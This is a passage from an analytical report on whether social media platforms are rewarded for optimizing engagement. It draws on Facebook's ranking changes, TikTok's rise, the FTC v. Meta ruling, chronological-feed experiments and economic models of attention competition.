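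The main changes to the weights came before the leak. Facebook cut the weight on "angry" reactions to zero in September 2020. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it reduced the maximum weight on live video from 600 times a like to 60. The New York Review of Books reported that Facebook began trials of a less political feed in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia in February. In August, a few weeks before the Journal's first story, Facebook expanded tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, said that the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. User surveys and criticism over the Capitol attack had pushed Facebook towards this position before Haugen's leak.

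The 2018 change helped Facebook's business at first. Tests that August showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. According to an internal note from November 2019, it increased daily users and revenue during 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but according to the note that Metz describes, people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people were watching less video elsewhere on the site.

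The gains did not last. By April 2018 the new ranking was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. Early in 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that Facebook would do better by improving how it ranked public content. This fits part of the hypothesis that hard optimization cancels its own gains. But Facebook responded by looking for a better way to raise engagement, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it considered giving up that aim.

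Publishers bore much of the harm. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site built around local forums. Facebook's revenue rose from $40.7 billion in 2017 to $86 billion in 2020. These totals include Instagram, so they don't measure the new ranking's value, but they rule out any large financial punishment in the three years before the leak.

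### The July 2018 share-price fall

On July 26, 2018, Facebook's shares fell 19%. Bloomberg (2018) put the loss at $119.4 billion, the most any American company had ever lost in a day. The drop came four months after newspapers revealed how Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had used data from tens of millions of Facebook users. The timing raises the question of whether investors were punishing the company for doing harm.

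Facebook's statements to investors the day before suggest that its share price fell mainly because of slower growth and higher costs. In its *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018), Facebook reported that quarterly revenue was up 42%, but David Wehner, the finance chief, warned that the growth rate would drop by a high single-digit percentage in each of the next two quarters. He also expected the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, to fall from 44% to the mid-30s over several years. On the same revenue, a fall from 44% to 35% would cut operating profit by about a fifth. If investors had expected the margin to hold, this forecast could justify a drop in the share price of roughly the size that followed. Forrester's *Facebook’s Latest Earnings Report Should Not Alter Marketers’ View* also attributed investors' alarm mainly to the margin.

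Wehner attributed slower growth to less favorable exchange rates, the promotion of Stories (a format that earned less from advertising), and the company's decision to give users more privacy choices. He did not mention the News Feed change, which Zuckerberg had praised earlier in the call. The Butler Eagle reported that analysts blamed the weak user numbers largely on the European Union's new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Zuckerberg said Facebook had lost about a million monthly users in Europe because of the law.

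Some investors have argued in court that privacy scandals caused the fall. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023) revived part of their lawsuit, holding that they had adequately alleged that revelations about Cambridge Analytica and other data sharing, "not any other factor", were responsible. Judges at that stage assume that the alleged facts are true, so the court did not decide what moved the price. In February, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026) let part of the case continue. Like the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 penalty, the suit concerns privacy, not ranking.

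Earlier share price movements suggest that investors worried about scandal mostly when they thought it would hurt earnings. The shares lost nearly 7% on the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica stories, then rose more than 9% in April when the company reported a good quarter. Investors were also quick to worry about Facebook limiting engagement. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook posts strong results* reported that the shares fell 4.5% after hours in January on news that people were spending less time on the site, and recovered once Wehner spoke to analysts.

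Earlier harm and slower growth are hard to separate completely as causes of the $119 billion loss, because Facebook was spending heavily to repair the damage from election meddling and data misuse. Zuckerberg told investors in July that spending on security would significantly reduce profits, so some of the loss was an indirect result of that harm. Very little of it can have been a response to the outrage that the new weights encouraged, because Facebook's researchers were only starting to notice that problem in the summer of 2018, and investors did not learn of their findings until three years later.

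## TikTok's rise and the rivals that copied it

In early 2019, Facebook's ranking team decided that it needed to get better at ranking public posts. The Chinese company ByteDance had already launched TikTok, an app that did little besides rank such posts, in the United States in 2018. TikTok had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020 and more than 170 million at the start of 2025.

Much of the best evidence on how TikTok's rise affected its rivals comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, had accused Meta of keeping an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg heard more than six weeks of testimony, read internal documents from Meta and its competitors, and ruled for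 Meta in November 2025.

### A feed that doesn't need friends

TikTok's For You feed chooses videos based on what a user has watched, whereas Facebook and Instagram began by showing posts from people the user knew. The software predicts which video the user will most want to see next and plays it. Americans spend more than 70% of their TikTok time in this feed. TikTok has tried to add a network of friends, but one of its executives estimated that fewer than 10% of users import their contacts, and the tab for friends' videos accounts for about 1% of time on the app.

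Recommending videos without relying on friends has some large advantages. A new user gets a full feed on the first day. The software can choose from everything anyone has uploaded, whereas a feed of friends' posts runs out. It also learns quickly, even if the user never likes or comments on anything, because the user either keeps watching each short video or swipes it away within seconds. Narayanan's figure of half a million videos in four years, at an hour a day, works out to about ten seconds per video.

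TikTok's growth had other causes besides its feed. Boasberg also pointed to smartphones, which 35% of Americans owned in 2011 and 91% in 2024, and to mobile data fast and cheap enough for video. Many people's friend lists were a decade old and had gone stale. People were also posting less in public and sending more to group chats. TikTok therefore arrived when friends' posts were becoming scarcer and less interesting, and an equally good feed might have grown more slowly in 2012.

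Meta attributed almost a quarter of the year-over-year loss in time on Instagram in 2019 to TikTok, before most Americans had tried the app. A document for Meta's board showed that use of its apps in the first half of 2020 was 5% lower than expected, partly because of TikTok. The company expected TikTok's growth to cost it $3 billion in advertising revenue. In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among those who had downloaded TikTok.

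### The copies

Meta added Reels, a stream of short videos from strangers, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Snapchat launched a similar feature, Spotlight, in November 2020, and YouTube brought its version, Shorts, to the United States in March 2021. Boasberg called all three transparent clones of TikTok. TikTok told Australian regulators that Reels, Shorts and its own videos were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable in function and user experience." In January 2023 Twitter, now X, named the ranked half of its home screen "For You."

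TikTok also copied its rivals. It added "stories", posts that disappear after a day, which Snapchat had popularized and Facebook and Instagram also added. Its friend features imitate Facebook's. But these additions stayed marginal on TikTok, while Reels came to dominate Meta's apps, as the court's figures for American users from early 2025 show.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
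| Change in that share over two years | down almost a quarter | down more than a third |
| Change in the share of time spent on Reels | more than doubled | more than tripled |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | under 15% | 5% |

Reels is now the most-used part of Facebook and takes up most of the time people spend on Instagram.

Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and was on track to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. It also showed fewer advertisements in Reels than in the main feed, so at first it earned less from each hour that users moved from the feed to Reels. TikTok's staff estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Companies don't usually accept losses like these to follow a fashion, so Reels is stronger evidence than a cheap new feature would be.

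Meta persisted with Reels because the feature did well in its own tests. When it gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld it from a control group, those with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that "nothing I can think of ever moved time by 48 percent." By comparison, TikTok's engineers thought a gain of 0.0111% across their app worth reporting. Meta ran a similar test on Facebook, with comparable results.

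The tests are good evidence that Reels kept people on Instagram, but much weaker evidence about whether it raised Meta's profits or how much of the company's income it produced. Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024, and its projected rate of return rose as its apps came to resemble TikTok. But Meta expected most of its revenue growth to come from making advertisements more relevant, which it could have done with a different feed.

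### Copying a format and copying an objective

These companies were already maximizing engagement before they copied TikTok. YouTube had optimized for watch time since 2012, Twitter had ranked its timeline by predicted interest since 2016, and Facebook was awarding points for comments and reshares by 2018. They copied TikTok's format of full-screen short videos by strangers, shown one after another. The spread of For You feeds is therefore poor evidence that TikTok's success led cautious companies to start optimizing for engagement.

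The success of TikTok's format is better evidence that companies were rewarded for optimizing harder. The same objective produces more engagement when the software has more to choose from and gets faster feedback, and the new format provided both. Facebook's old feed could reorder posts from a user's friends, but it couldn't replace them with more engaging posts from strangers. X is the weakest example because its feed already included posts from strangers and still consists mostly of short texts, so its new tab changed the feed's name more than the way it ranked posts.

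In 2018 Meta moved to favour conversations with friends, but two years later it began filling its apps with strangers' videos. Boasberg described Meta's goal as getting people to spend as much time on the apps as possible.

TikTok wasn't the only reason for that reversal. An internal Instagram presentation attributed the shortage of friends' posts to friends posting less, and described ranking as an unlikely cause. Facebook also tested showing some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and the time they spent hardly changed in either case. If the company's goal is to maximize time spent, this result gives it no reason to protect friends' posts. The result might have been different if the test had counted conversations.

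### Measuring where people go instead

The FTC's case depended on who Meta's competitors were. The agency argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, in a market for keeping up with friends and family that Meta would have dominated. Meta replied that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

Courts usually settle such disputes by imagining that one company owned every product in the proposed market and asking whether it could profit by raising prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to another product, that product belongs in the market too. Because these apps are free, Boasberg asked instead whether Meta could profit by making them significantly worse, such as by adding more ads. Nobody had measured that directly, so he relied on what people did when an app became costly to use or disappeared.

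He thought the best evidence was an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked how long they spent on each phone app for four weeks. Over the next four weeks he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and gave a control group a fixed weekly payment. The people he paid to cut back reduced their use by about two-thirds.

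In both groups, more of the freed time went to YouTube than to any other app. But people spend a lot of time on YouTube anyway, so they might have gone there out of habit and not as a replacement. List corrected for this with a ratio:

ratio = share of the freed time that went to an app / share of time the app had before

An app that had 10% of someone's time and got 10% of the freed time scores 1, which suggests no special role as a substitute. If it got 27% of the freed time, it would score 2.7.

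| | Meta's other app | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to use Facebook less | 4.0 (Instagram) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Paid to use Instagram less | 2.4 (Facebook) | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

No other app scored much above 1. Snapchat, which the FTC considered a close competitor of Facebook and Instagram, scored below both apps the agency wanted to exclude from the market. The differences are small, and Snapchat does look like a substitute, but the table makes it hard to defend a market that includes Snapchat and leaves out TikTok.

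Outages and bans provided a cruder test under more natural conditions.

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage of 90 minutes, 2018 | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India's ban on TikTok, from 2020 | After nine months, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram |
| Outage of Meta's apps for several hours, October 2021 | Turned most to TikTok, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much time as TikTok |
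| TikTok shutdown of about half a day in the US, January 2025 | Spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram and 10% or 12% more on Facebook, depending on the data used |

List compared India with a weighted average of other countries where use of Meta's apps had followed the same pattern before India banned TikTok. In those countries, time on Facebook didn't change and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%. By this estimate, the ban roughly doubled the time Indians spent on Instagram. Some of the increase may instead be due to Reels, a copy of TikTok that Instagram introduced the same year and that Indians could use after losing TikTok.

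Boasberg admitted other weaknesses in the evidence. An outage lasts hours, a ban removes an app instead of making it slightly worse, and India differs from the United States. Meta also hired the expert behind the payment experiment. But the results all pointed the same way, and the FTC had no measurements of its own to counter them.

The agency argued instead that Meta had simply entered a second market. It compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which keeps its hold on groceries when it starts selling pet food and competing with pet shops. The comparison is weak because people had been leaving Meta's apps for TikTok before Reels existed, when Meta had little short video to offer. In the Instagram test, people with Reels also spent less time on the main feed, where they would have seen friends' posts. Boasberg acknowledged that a stranger's video differs from a friend's photograph, but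 the two still compete for people's spare time.

In a market that included TikTok and YouTube, Meta had only about 30% of the time people spent. Excluding YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54% in 2025. One of Meta's experts estimated 58% for 2022, so the share seemed to be falling. Courts seldom find a monopoly when a company's share is below about 65%. Some usage data suggested that people in the United States and Canada now spent more time on TikTok than on either Facebook or Instagram.

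These numbers support the hypothesis that optimizing hard for engagement is rewarded. TikTok, the most purely algorithmic of the large platforms, took audience from Meta, a much richer company with a head start of more than a decade, and Meta kept its users partly by becoming more like TikTok. Economists try to explain this situation with models of competition for attention, in which a company copies a rival because it would lose even more by not doing so.

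### What users said

Boasberg concluded that Meta's move to Reels gave its customers what they wanted. Users had told Meta in surveys that they would like to see more from their friends, but he gave those answers little weight because the users' behavior didn't match them.

That is a sensible rule for an antitrust case, because the court needs to know where people would go, not whether they would be glad they went. As a claim about what people want, it makes the mistake Kleinberg and colleagues warn against, because a 48% increase in time doesn't show whether the videos were better or just harder to stop watching. People with Reels quit at a lower rate, which is somewhat better evidence that they liked it.

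The trial also produced evidence on whether a bad reputation hurts a platform. Meta regularly asks users whether it cares about them and whether its apps are good for the world. Their answers became less favourable over the years, with the largest drop after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Yet the company's researchers found no significant and consistent effect on how often people posted, commented or clicked "like", or on advertising revenue. The FTC took this as a sign that unhappy users had nowhere else to go. Boasberg thought that the surveys mostly reflected news coverage, and that users had plenty of alternatives if they wanted one.

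On either interpretation, users' reactions to scandal did Meta little harm. But the study may have missed a slow effect. People who gradually moved to other apps over several years because they distrusted Meta would be hard to distinguish from people who just preferred TikTok.

### The appeal

The FTC has asked the federal appeals court in Washington to revive the case. In August 2026 Meta urged the court to refuse and repeated the figures for friends' posts in its two main feeds, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was among the outside groups supporting Meta, as Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reported. The FTC was still pressing its appeal on October 6, when MediaPost published *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). A reversal could change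 which companies legally count as Meta's competitors, but it would not change the fact that people went to TikTok when Meta's apps went down.

### A penalty for ownership

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. Apart from bans such as India's, this was the most severe action any government has taken against TikTok, but it had little to do with how the app ranks videos. Legislators worried that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. An American company could have run the same software, with the same objective, without breaking this law.

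TikTok shut down in January 2025 as the ban was about to take effect. A year later, ByteDance sold 80% of the business handling American users' data security to a joint venture under American control but kept the operations that bring in revenue, according to 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. According to a Forbes report relayed in 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026), the venture dates from December 2025, its investors include the software company Oracle and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and ByteDance must share both ownership and revenue with these investors.

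The sale hurt ByteDance, but it gave rivals no reason to optimize less for engagement. If anything, they gained from the threat to TikTok, since most of its users went to Meta's apps when it shut down. Other proceedings do concern the app's design, including the European Union's preliminary findings against the For You feed and a lawsuit by Alabama that TikTok settled in 2026.

### How large TikTok and ByteDance have become

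ByteDance is a private company, so most of its financial figures come from unnamed people who have seen its accounts. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that revenue rose by around 30% in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) put that revenue at $120 billion and attributed much of the growth to TikTok's advertising and online shopping outside China. Meta's revenue for the same six months was $117 billion, also up 30%.

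ByteDance is thus about as large as Meta, which spent the most on imitating TikTok, and the two are growing at the same rate. TikTok brings in only part of ByteDance's revenue. The biggest source is Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and the company also has other apps and AI products. According to 董, over 30% of ByteDance's revenue came from outside China, nearly all of it from TikTok. That implies overseas revenue of at least $36 billion in six months. In 2024 the overseas share was 25%.

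The subsidiary that runs TikTok in the UK, Europe and Latin America had revenue of $9.1 billion in 2025, according to its British accounts. That was up 45.7% in a year and more than three times its 2022 revenue. The subsidiary also made its first profit, 凤凰网 reports. TikTok had therefore spent years building an audience in these regions before making a profit there, much as Meta accepted lower advertising revenue on Reels to get people watching.

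Forbes put ByteDance's revenue for the whole of 2025 at $186 billion, while The Information put it at about $200 billion. The single-digit percentage fall in first-half profit came from spending on AI and doesn't suggest that the feeds were earning less.

Investors value ByteDance far below Meta despite their similar revenue. In November 2026 the company planned to buy back shares at a valuation of about $400 billion, 20% more than a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. A firm that tracks private share sales had valued it at $630 billion, when Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion. Shares that are hard to sell usually trade at a discount, and the risk of further action against a Chinese owner probably lowers the price too. Neither reason would apply to a US-listed rival that copied the feed.

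## What platforms lose when they hold back

Meta copied TikTok after estimating how much time and revenue it was losing to the app. Other experiments have measured what a platform loses when it chooses to forgo engagement.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

The best-known test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues ran it with researchers at Meta and published the results in *Science* in 2023. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. From late September to late December, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the platform's usual ranking. Meta could not block or censor the findings.

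Cunningham and colleagues estimate that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Prithvi Iyer (2023) gives a fall of 73% in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, but that figure seems to come from a different comparison, in which the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. The participants were therefore unusually heavy users, and lighter users might react differently.

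Some of the lost time went to competitors. Over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 hours).

Companies have run similar tests themselves. The table lists several that Cunningham and colleagues collected, along with a second experiment in which Guess's team removed reshared posts from the feed.

| Change | Platform | Length of test | Effect on use |
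|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly chronological feed | Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling |
| Mostly chronological feed | Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Mostly chronological feed | Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Chronological feed | Twitter, from 2016 | Years | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |
| No reshared posts | Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | About 5% less time |

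The tests differ too much to compare exactly, but they suggest that ten days is too short to measure the full loss. If Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion had fallen in proportion to time spent, chronological feeds for everyone would have cost the company roughly $9 billion to $17 billion a year. The actual loss could have been smaller, because advertisers might have paid more for the remaining space, or larger if use had kept falling.

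The loss also depends on what a platform gives up. Removing reshares reduced time spent on the platform by about a quarter as much as a chronological feed did, and Iyer reports no significant move to other platforms. Removing them also cut the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%, but users knew less about the news because most reshared news came from trustworthy sources.

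The chronological feed's content wasn't clearly better, either. On Facebook, it almost halved the amount of uncivil content but raised the share of untrustworthy content by about 70%. People's political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not measurably change. Ravi Iyer, who spent more than four years at Meta, and Schroeder argue in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023) that a chronological feed is a poor baseline because it can include every post from every group a user has joined and doesn't penalize people who post constantly. They expect that a feed made up only of friends' original posts would perform very differently. The 20% loss therefore applies to only one, rather clumsy, alternative.

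### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta also altered the control group's ranking through 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, which were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The *Science* paper did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period.

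Guess's team had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. To estimate roughly how much the emergency changes might matter, we can set the chronological feed's share at 100, which makes the algorithmic feed's share 59. If the changes had lowered that share by 24%, it would have been 59/0.76, or about 78, without them. The algorithm's advantage would then shrink from 41% to 22%. This probably overcorrects, because the changes applied for only about half of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

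Guess and his co-authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers shouldn't apply the result to other periods. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reported that they stood by their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, agreed that Facebook had announced them publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much.

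The critics have the stronger argument about misinformation, since a reader of the original paper could easily have mistaken an emergency setting for the normal one. But the dispute has little effect on the finding that time spent fell, and may even mean that the measured fall is too small. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some Facebook employees have said that the company withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth. If the safeguards did reduce engagement, the control group was also using a restrained feed, and the fall in time spent would have been larger if the chronological feed had been compared with the ordinary one.

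### Switching feeds on X

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological tab and the For You tab, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid nearly 5,000 active American users to stay on a randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had been using For You before.

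Among people who started on the chronological tab, moving to For You raised an engagement index by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). Of those who moved, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Leaving For You lowered the index by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

Users may have lost little by leaving because the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed. People who switched to For You began following more accounts run by conservative political activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. Their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but leaving For You did not move opinions back. Neither switch changed how hostile people felt towards the other party.

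If this explanation is right, a platform that turned off its algorithm could keep some of the engagement it had built up, at least for a while. But the engagement results are less certain than the political ones. Participants reported their own use, and the margins of error are wide enough that the gain from turning the algorithm on and the loss from turning it off could be the same size. Twitter's much longer test, in which people saw 38% fewer tweets, is better evidence about the eventual loss.

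A platform that holds back may lose time that its users didn't value much. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in early 2023 about the top ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Users wanted the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political choices less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the same algorithm increased the time people spent on the site.

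The researchers then reordered each feed to start with the tweets that people said they wanted. This made the feeds less angry and less partisan, mostly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. They had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder and did not test the new order as a working feed, so they couldn't measure how much user time a platform would lose by using it.

### Smaller changes to the ranking

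A platform can hold back without abandoning its algorithm. In an experiment reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find hostile political posts in people's X feeds and move them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts for ten days made people feel somewhat warmer towards the other party and, as Milli and colleagues note, did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts.

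The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested this approach for longer and on more platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, held a competition for alternative ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They then used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Of the 9,386 people in the final sample, 2,729 kept the ordinary feeds and the rest got one of these five:

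| Algorithm | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes of the two parties |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties |
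| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of differing politics |

On average, the new algorithms reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes, for a net loss of only about 15 seconds a day. Hostility between the parties fell slightly, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is roughly how much it has risen every two and a half years in the United States.

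Engagement fell slightly on two of the three platforms, so the paper's subtitle, which refers to reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", is accurate only for X. The organizers don't know why the results differed. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. A change that reduces use by a few seconds on a desktop might reduce it more in an app that people open many times a day.

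People's experience of the platforms also got slightly worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the organizers hadn't tested the algorithms enough on users first, or that news about political opponents is unpleasant. If the second is right, a platform can't assume that its users will like a more civil feed.

### Losses that turned into gains

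Some kinds of restraint reduce use only temporarily. In a Facebook test, people who received fewer notifications used the site less at first but more after a year. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell for the first few weeks and then recovered.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an even longer test, in which Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality posts from the feeds of a random group of users. The most important penalties were on clickbait and on sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month without them, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else.

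Even a company that cares only about engagement might make the mistake of removing a penalty on clickbait, because the removal would look like a success in the usual test of a week or two.

Platforms now use non-engagement signals to correct for this. Five of the seven companies at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used surveys about individual posts in their rankings, as YouTube does with its star ratings. Software has to predict most of the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Like predictions of engagement, they may still be useful in aggregate.

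The results of using such signals are encouraging, but they mostly concern quality rather than retention. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Another Facebook model predicted which posts people would dislike, based on signals such as clicks on the "x" that hides a post. It reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and raised the share of posts people thought worth their time. Several companies at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Many of the people making these claims work for the platforms.

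Where these methods raise retention, using them is no more a sacrifice than YouTube's switch to watch time was. The tests therefore show that platforms can remove some of their worst content without serious harm to their business, but not that they can stop trying to maximize use without losing any of it.

Companies can also make restraint optional, and they lose less that way because few people change their settings. When Instagram let users choose to hide the number of likes on posts, only 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. The European Union's requirement that large platforms offer a non-personalized feed may have little effect for the same reason. But estimates of how many people would use such a feed vary. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed, while 24% of the active users in Gauthier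 and colleagues' experiment had been using the chronological tab.

### Companies that promised something different

A few companies have tried to make restraint part of their appeal. Pinterest, where people collect pictures of things they might make or buy, presents itself as a more positive alternative to other social media. Two of its employees helped write the review of non-engagement signals. Pinterest had 553 million monthly users at the end of 2024 and revenue of $3.6 billion that year, while Meta's advertising revenue was about 44 times as large.

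Pinterest has grown large without copying TikTok's whole approach, but it is a poor test of what platforms lose when they hold back. It still uses predicted engagement to rank pictures, and advertisers value its users because many are already planning to buy something.

The French app BeReal went much further. It prompted users to post one unedited photograph a day, at an unpredictable time, and gave them little reason to stay afterwards. It became very popular in 2022, but many users soon lost interest, and the games company Voodoo bought it for €500 million in 2024. An app that people use for only a few minutes a day has few chances to show advertisements or to win people back once the novelty fades.

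Bluesky, a rival to X, lets people read posts in chronological order or choose among ranked feeds built by other users. By late 2025 it had about 40 million registered accounts, far fewer than X, and it did not sell advertising. Many people joined because they disliked changes at X under Elon Musk, so Bluesky's growth isn't clearly a reward for its feeds. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building ranking software that Bluesky users will be able to choose. This could test whether people want a less divisive feed when nobody is paying them to try it.

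None of the three has shown that a platform can hold back and still earn anything like Meta's revenue. They also started with far fewer users, so their size is weak evidence of what would happen if Facebook or TikTok adopted the same design.

### Changing the feed for everyone

Most of these experiments changed the feed for only a small group of users. If a platform changed it for everyone, the loss could be larger or smaller. People with chronological feeds in 2020 liked and commented less, but their friends still got likes and comments from other users. If everyone responded less, people might also post less, and users would then have less reason to return because there would be less to see.

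Publishers and politicians could have the opposite effect. In a small test, they have no reason to change what they post, because nearly all of their audience still has the old ranking. Iyer and Schroeder think the greatest harm of ranking by engagement may come from the divisive posts it encourages publishers and politicians to write. A platform-wide change could remove that incentive, which might improve the posts available to every user. The Polish party's turn to negative campaigning after Facebook's 2018 ranking change suggests that this incentive is real.

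The closest thing to a test on all users came that winter, when Facebook's changes to its feed cut use by about 5%. Fortune (2018) reported that revenue and profit kept rising. But Facebook had no comparison group for the platform as a whole, and its advertising business was growing so fast that the growth could have hidden a considerable loss.

How much a platform loses by holding back also depends on what its rivals do. People with chronological feeds moved to TikTok and YouTube, which had not changed their own ranking. A platform that holds back alone can expect to lose some users this way, but if every large platform had to hold back, people would have fewer places to go for a more engaging feed. Meta's 2026 settlement with the US states reflects this concern, since some of its stricter limits on teenagers' use depend on whether competitors accept similar terms.

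## Economic models of competition for attention

In some economic models competition restrains platforms, while in others it makes them optimize harder for engagement. The result depends mainly on how easily users can leave, how much they lose by leaving while others stay, and whether they notice that a feed is bad for them. Economists usually expect competition to punish a company that makes its product worse, because customers can go elsewhere, and some critics of social media reason the same way. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025) argues that competition authorities could weaken the incentive for addictive features, if necessary by splitting social media platforms from the rest of their owners' businesses.

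### Competing for the same hours

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models competition between platforms that choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but each extra minute on it is more tempting once the user has joined. The user foresees this when deciding which platforms to join, then divides a limited amount of attention among them. Each platform earns revenue in proportion to the attention it gets.

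Users lose less by refusing a platform when it has a rival, so the platform has to stay worth joining. But the platform can also take attention from that rival by becoming more addictive.

In one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples, an app with addictiveness d that gets attention a is worth 1 − e^−(a − d) to the user, and each unit of attention costs the user 0.5. Solving the example for two amounts of available attention gives these results:

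| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.07 | 0.112 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.072 |

When the user has only 0.6 units of attention available, a single platform already gets all of it, so it gains nothing by being addictive. With two platforms, the user splits attention so that the last moment on each is equally rewarding. The first platform then gets 0.3 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the addictiveness of the first and second platforms. Either platform can therefore take 0.01 from the other by raising its addictiveness by 0.02. Both keep doing this until the user is about to drop one of them. Each platform ends up with the same 0.3 it had at the start, and the user is worse off.

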